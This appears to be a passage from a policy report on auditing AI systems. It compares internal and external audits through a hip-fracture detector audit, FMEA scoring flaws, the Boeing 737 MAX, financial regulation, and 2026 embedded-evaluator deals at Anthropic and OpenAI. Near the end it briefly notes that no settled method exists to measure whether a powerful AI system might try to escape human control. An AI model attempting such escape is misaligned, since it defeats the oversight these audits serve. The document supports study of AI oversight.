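In a companion study, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a hip-fracture detector trained on 45,786 X-ray images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They first compared it with five radiologists on 400 other images from the hospital, half of which showed fractures. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy hip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.994, and the radiologists' was 0.969.

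That comparison counted a radiologist's answer as positive only if it was "definitely fracture". Also counting less certain answers raised the radiologists' score to 0.985, but the model still looked excellent.

The first serious problem appeared when the researchers tested the model on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center. Its AUC was still 0.980, meaning that it still tended to score fractures higher than healthy hips, but it missed 10 of 40 fractures (25%), compared with 4.5% in the Adelaide test. The cut-off chosen in Adelaide, 0.62, was far too high for the Stanford images. The researchers had to lower it to 0.0001 to catch more than 95% of the fractures, and the model then raised false alarms for about 12% of the healthy hips. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered the original setting clinically unusable at Stanford. They found the problem through ordinary external validation,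 meaning a test on data from another institution, and did not need the SMACTR-style audit to find it.

The audit found two other problems. The researchers carried out an FMEA, then compared the model's performance across ages, sexes and types of fracture, and saw nothing obviously wrong. A radiologist then looked at all ten of the model's errors on the 400 images and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team searched the images again and found six patients with severe deformities or with Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone. The model was wrong about three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% overall. It had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would have considered obvious.

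The tool made three errors in six cases, which is too few cases to estimate an error rate reliably. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%, and even that understates the uncertainty, because the radiologist chose the category after seeing the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are not statistically robust, and say the audit is meant to find possible weaknesses. Liu and colleagues recommend more monitoring and suggest that, if the problem is confirmed, the hospital could exclude patients with deformed hips from the tool's intended use.

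Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist and a senior author of the medical framework, ran the audit. Oakden-Rayner had also helped to write the original paper on the detector, so this was close to an internal audit, by someone who knew the system well. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis (2022) credits William Gale with developing the model and running it on the test images. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, Oakden-Rayner said that only the audit had detected the errors on abnormal bones and the obvious fracture.

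The case is good evidence that an audit can find faults hidden by a high average score. It is weaker evidence for the methods from aerospace, because an expert's review of the errors revealed the faults, after the FMEA and the planned comparisons. The audit also didn't test the model for racial bias, one of the harms SMACTR was designed to find, because the researchers had no data on patients' race or ethnicity.

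### How reliable are the FMEA scores?

Liu and colleagues recommend FMEA but warn that its results in clinical settings can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. Because teams multiply their scores, a small disagreement between them can have a large effect. Suppose one team gives a failure mode 6 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 4 for detection, and another team scores it one point higher on each. Their risk priority numbers are 120 and 210. Under the tablet manufacturer's rule of acting on anything above 125, only the second team would have to act.

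Multiplying scores can hide a severe risk, as with the bicycle cable, and it can also give very different risks the same number. The hip-fracture audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. It left out detection because hospital staff could not easily have caught most of the errors, so nearly every failure mode would have received the same detection score. On these scales, a failure that could injure or kill someone but happens at most once in six months (4 × 1) gets the same number as one that happens several times a day but leaves the patient unharmed and requires no intervention (1 × 4).

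| Invented failure | Severity | Occurrence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a fracture and the patient dies | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The result takes a few extra seconds to appear | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A hospital that relied on the risk priority number would treat a rare death and a daily nuisance as equally urgent. Liu and colleagues call the number "arbitrary" and advise auditors to use it only to decide which risks to examine first. They warn against setting a threshold for acceptable risk, which the tablet manufacturer did, and think FMEA is valuable mainly for the discussion it starts.

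## Can a company's own auditors hold it to account?

SMACTR's auditors work for the company they examine and report mainly to colleagues. Raji and colleagues admit that such auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people under audit, which makes it hard to stay objective. They warn that an audit could turn into reputation management, and advise auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the organisation's. In industries such as aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, they note, internal audit is part of "a broader system of required quality checks and balances", but Google faced no comparable requirements in 2020.

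### How much does inside access help?

Outsiders can find serious faults by testing a system themselves. Researchers discovered the hip-fracture detector's worst problem, that it missed 25% of fractures at Stanford, by running it on new images with known answers. Any hospital with a few dozen such images could do the same. Liu and colleagues therefore give hospitals their own role in the medical audit, alongside the developer's. A hospital can't retrain the model, but it can control where and how staff use it.

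Output tests are much weaker evidence that a system is safe. If an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, the system might fail as often as once in 1,000 uses. Even that figure assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to check whether a harmful ability remains despite its safety training. Documents and training data help explain why a fault arose. The paper suggests that outside auditors could have this access too, for example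 by working at a secure site on the company's premises.

So a company could give auditors access without employing them. Auditors on staff can still raise problems earlier, while a design is easy to change, but this helps only if managers are willing to listen.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Raji and colleagues mention the 737 MAX as a reminder that "safety is never finished". The manufacturer's own safety analysis failed, and so did the official check on it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led a system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

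Boeing had assessed this hazard. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) explained in its final report on the first crash that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Under this optimistic rating, Boeing did not have to examine the failure more rigorously with FMEA, the tool that SMACTR borrows from aerospace, and its engineers did not use it fully.

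Some people at Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. The House committee documented cases in which they knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Many felt this pressure even though they acted for a regulator, which gave them more formal authority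 than a SMACTR auditor would have.

The FAA did not make up for this. A regulator that relies on a company for information can repeat the company's mistakes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

The outside authorities could act after the crashes. Regulators grounded the aircraft, for about 20 months in the United States, and investigators obtained internal records that Boeing probably would not have volunteered. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them.

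### Inspectors and outside auditors

A medical device maker must audit its own quality system, and the auditors may not audit their own work. FDA inspectors then visit, read the records, question staff and give the company a written list of any problems. The FDA can follow up with a public warning letter, and can ask a court to have products seized or stop their sale.

Until the rules changed in February 2026, the FDA did not inspect internal audit reports, so that companies would audit themselves candidly. Inspectors may now read them, which will make it harder for managers to ignore an unfavorable audit but may lead auditors to write more cautiously. SMACTR's auditors do not have that reason for caution, because no inspector has a right to see the algorithmic design history file.

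In finance, the WorldCom fraud shows what internal auditors can achieve. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at the American telecoms company found that accountants had recorded ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated profits. The chief financial officer asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she went to the head of the board's audit committee, which oversees the accounts. The company soon admitted to $3.8 billion of false entries that its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed.

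Here the insiders did better than the outsiders, but they needed someone to take the findings to who was senior to the chief financial officer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed a few weeks later, strengthened that route for companies listed on American stock exchanges:

- Independent directors on the audit committee hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor.
- The chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.
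- Management assesses the company's financial controls each year, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them.
- A public board inspects the audit firms.
- Employees who report fraud have legal protection against retaliation.

Company X has no equivalent of any of these. If its executives asked a SMACTR auditor to postpone the review of the child-abuse tool, the framework provides nobody for the auditor to appeal to.

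### Raji's later work on outside auditors

Two years after SMACTR, Raji, Xu and colleagues turned to external auditing in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI companies accountable. Much depends on arrangements such as who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad result. They proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, to show where audits are needed, and a board to oversee the auditors.

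Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people working in the field and interviewed ten. They recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings published. They also wanted auditors to involve the people most at risk of harm, and suggested that auditors be formally accredited.

These papers add to the 2020 position more than they revise it, since Raji and colleagues had already described internal audits as a complement to external ones. The 2020 framework let the company decide whether to hold an audit and what to release, but the later proposals would take away much of that choice.

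An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that an outside auditor can be as compromised as an employee if the company picks and pays the auditor. Factories there had to hire outside firms to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these firms systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

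### Outsiders with inside access

In autumn 2026, two AI companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

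The terms differ a good deal, even within OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for a team of six | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests and records |
| Publication | Publishes its risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | Controls its own report, but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
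| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

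METR's first results show what this kind of access can add. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

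In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An ordinary external auditor would not have seen the private figures, and an employee who had seen them could not normally have published a disagreement.

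Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

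The redactions soon led to a dispute with the UK Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) asked again, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December, and argued that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the report from a committee doing essential scrutiny. The letter could only request the report, whereas an FDA inspector could demand a device maker's audit report.

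OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. It also decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

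Transluce's terms let it take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. This resembles the financial model because it lets an outside evaluator bypass managers, as the audit committee let Cooper do. However, the Safety and Security Committee still belongs to the organisation under review.

Access to employees is a weaker point. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to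 deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but it would also discourage private warnings from worried engineers. SMACTR relies on interviews to find out why a team made its choices, so on this point an internal auditor could be better placed than outsiders. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning from researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

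Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators more freedom in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Yet people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026) that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear isn't unreasonable, since an evaluator may later work with a competitor. But the same information can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk.

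### Who gives the evaluators their authority?

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

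METR contradicted Anthropic in November, two months after Gyges wrote, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can compel much less than a bank supervisor can. A bank can't choose its supervisors or send them away, and they can order it to change its conduct. However, they usually keep their findings confidential, so METR tells the public more than they would.

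Auditors' funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment supports that view, but it changed how auditors were paid, selected and checked all at once, so it can't show how much changing the payment alone would achieve.

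Even a fully independent evaluator would have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies therefore don't make standard claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. An accountant can check a balance sheet against accounting rules, but METR has to form a judgement from ambiguous evidence. This makes the redactions more harmful, because other experts can't check how METR reached its judgement.

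### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge leaves the terms to negotiation.

The European Union goes further but still leaves much to developers. Its AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance and requires an outside body for only some. For the most capable general-purpose models, a 2025 code of practice calls for independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the code, companies should also assign responsibility for internal assurance, for example to a head of internal audit. Signing the code is optional, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

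California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, giving them a little of the protection that Sarbanes-Oxley gave to people who report fraud.

New York City's law on hiring tools requires an independent audit each year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may still have complied, because the law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.
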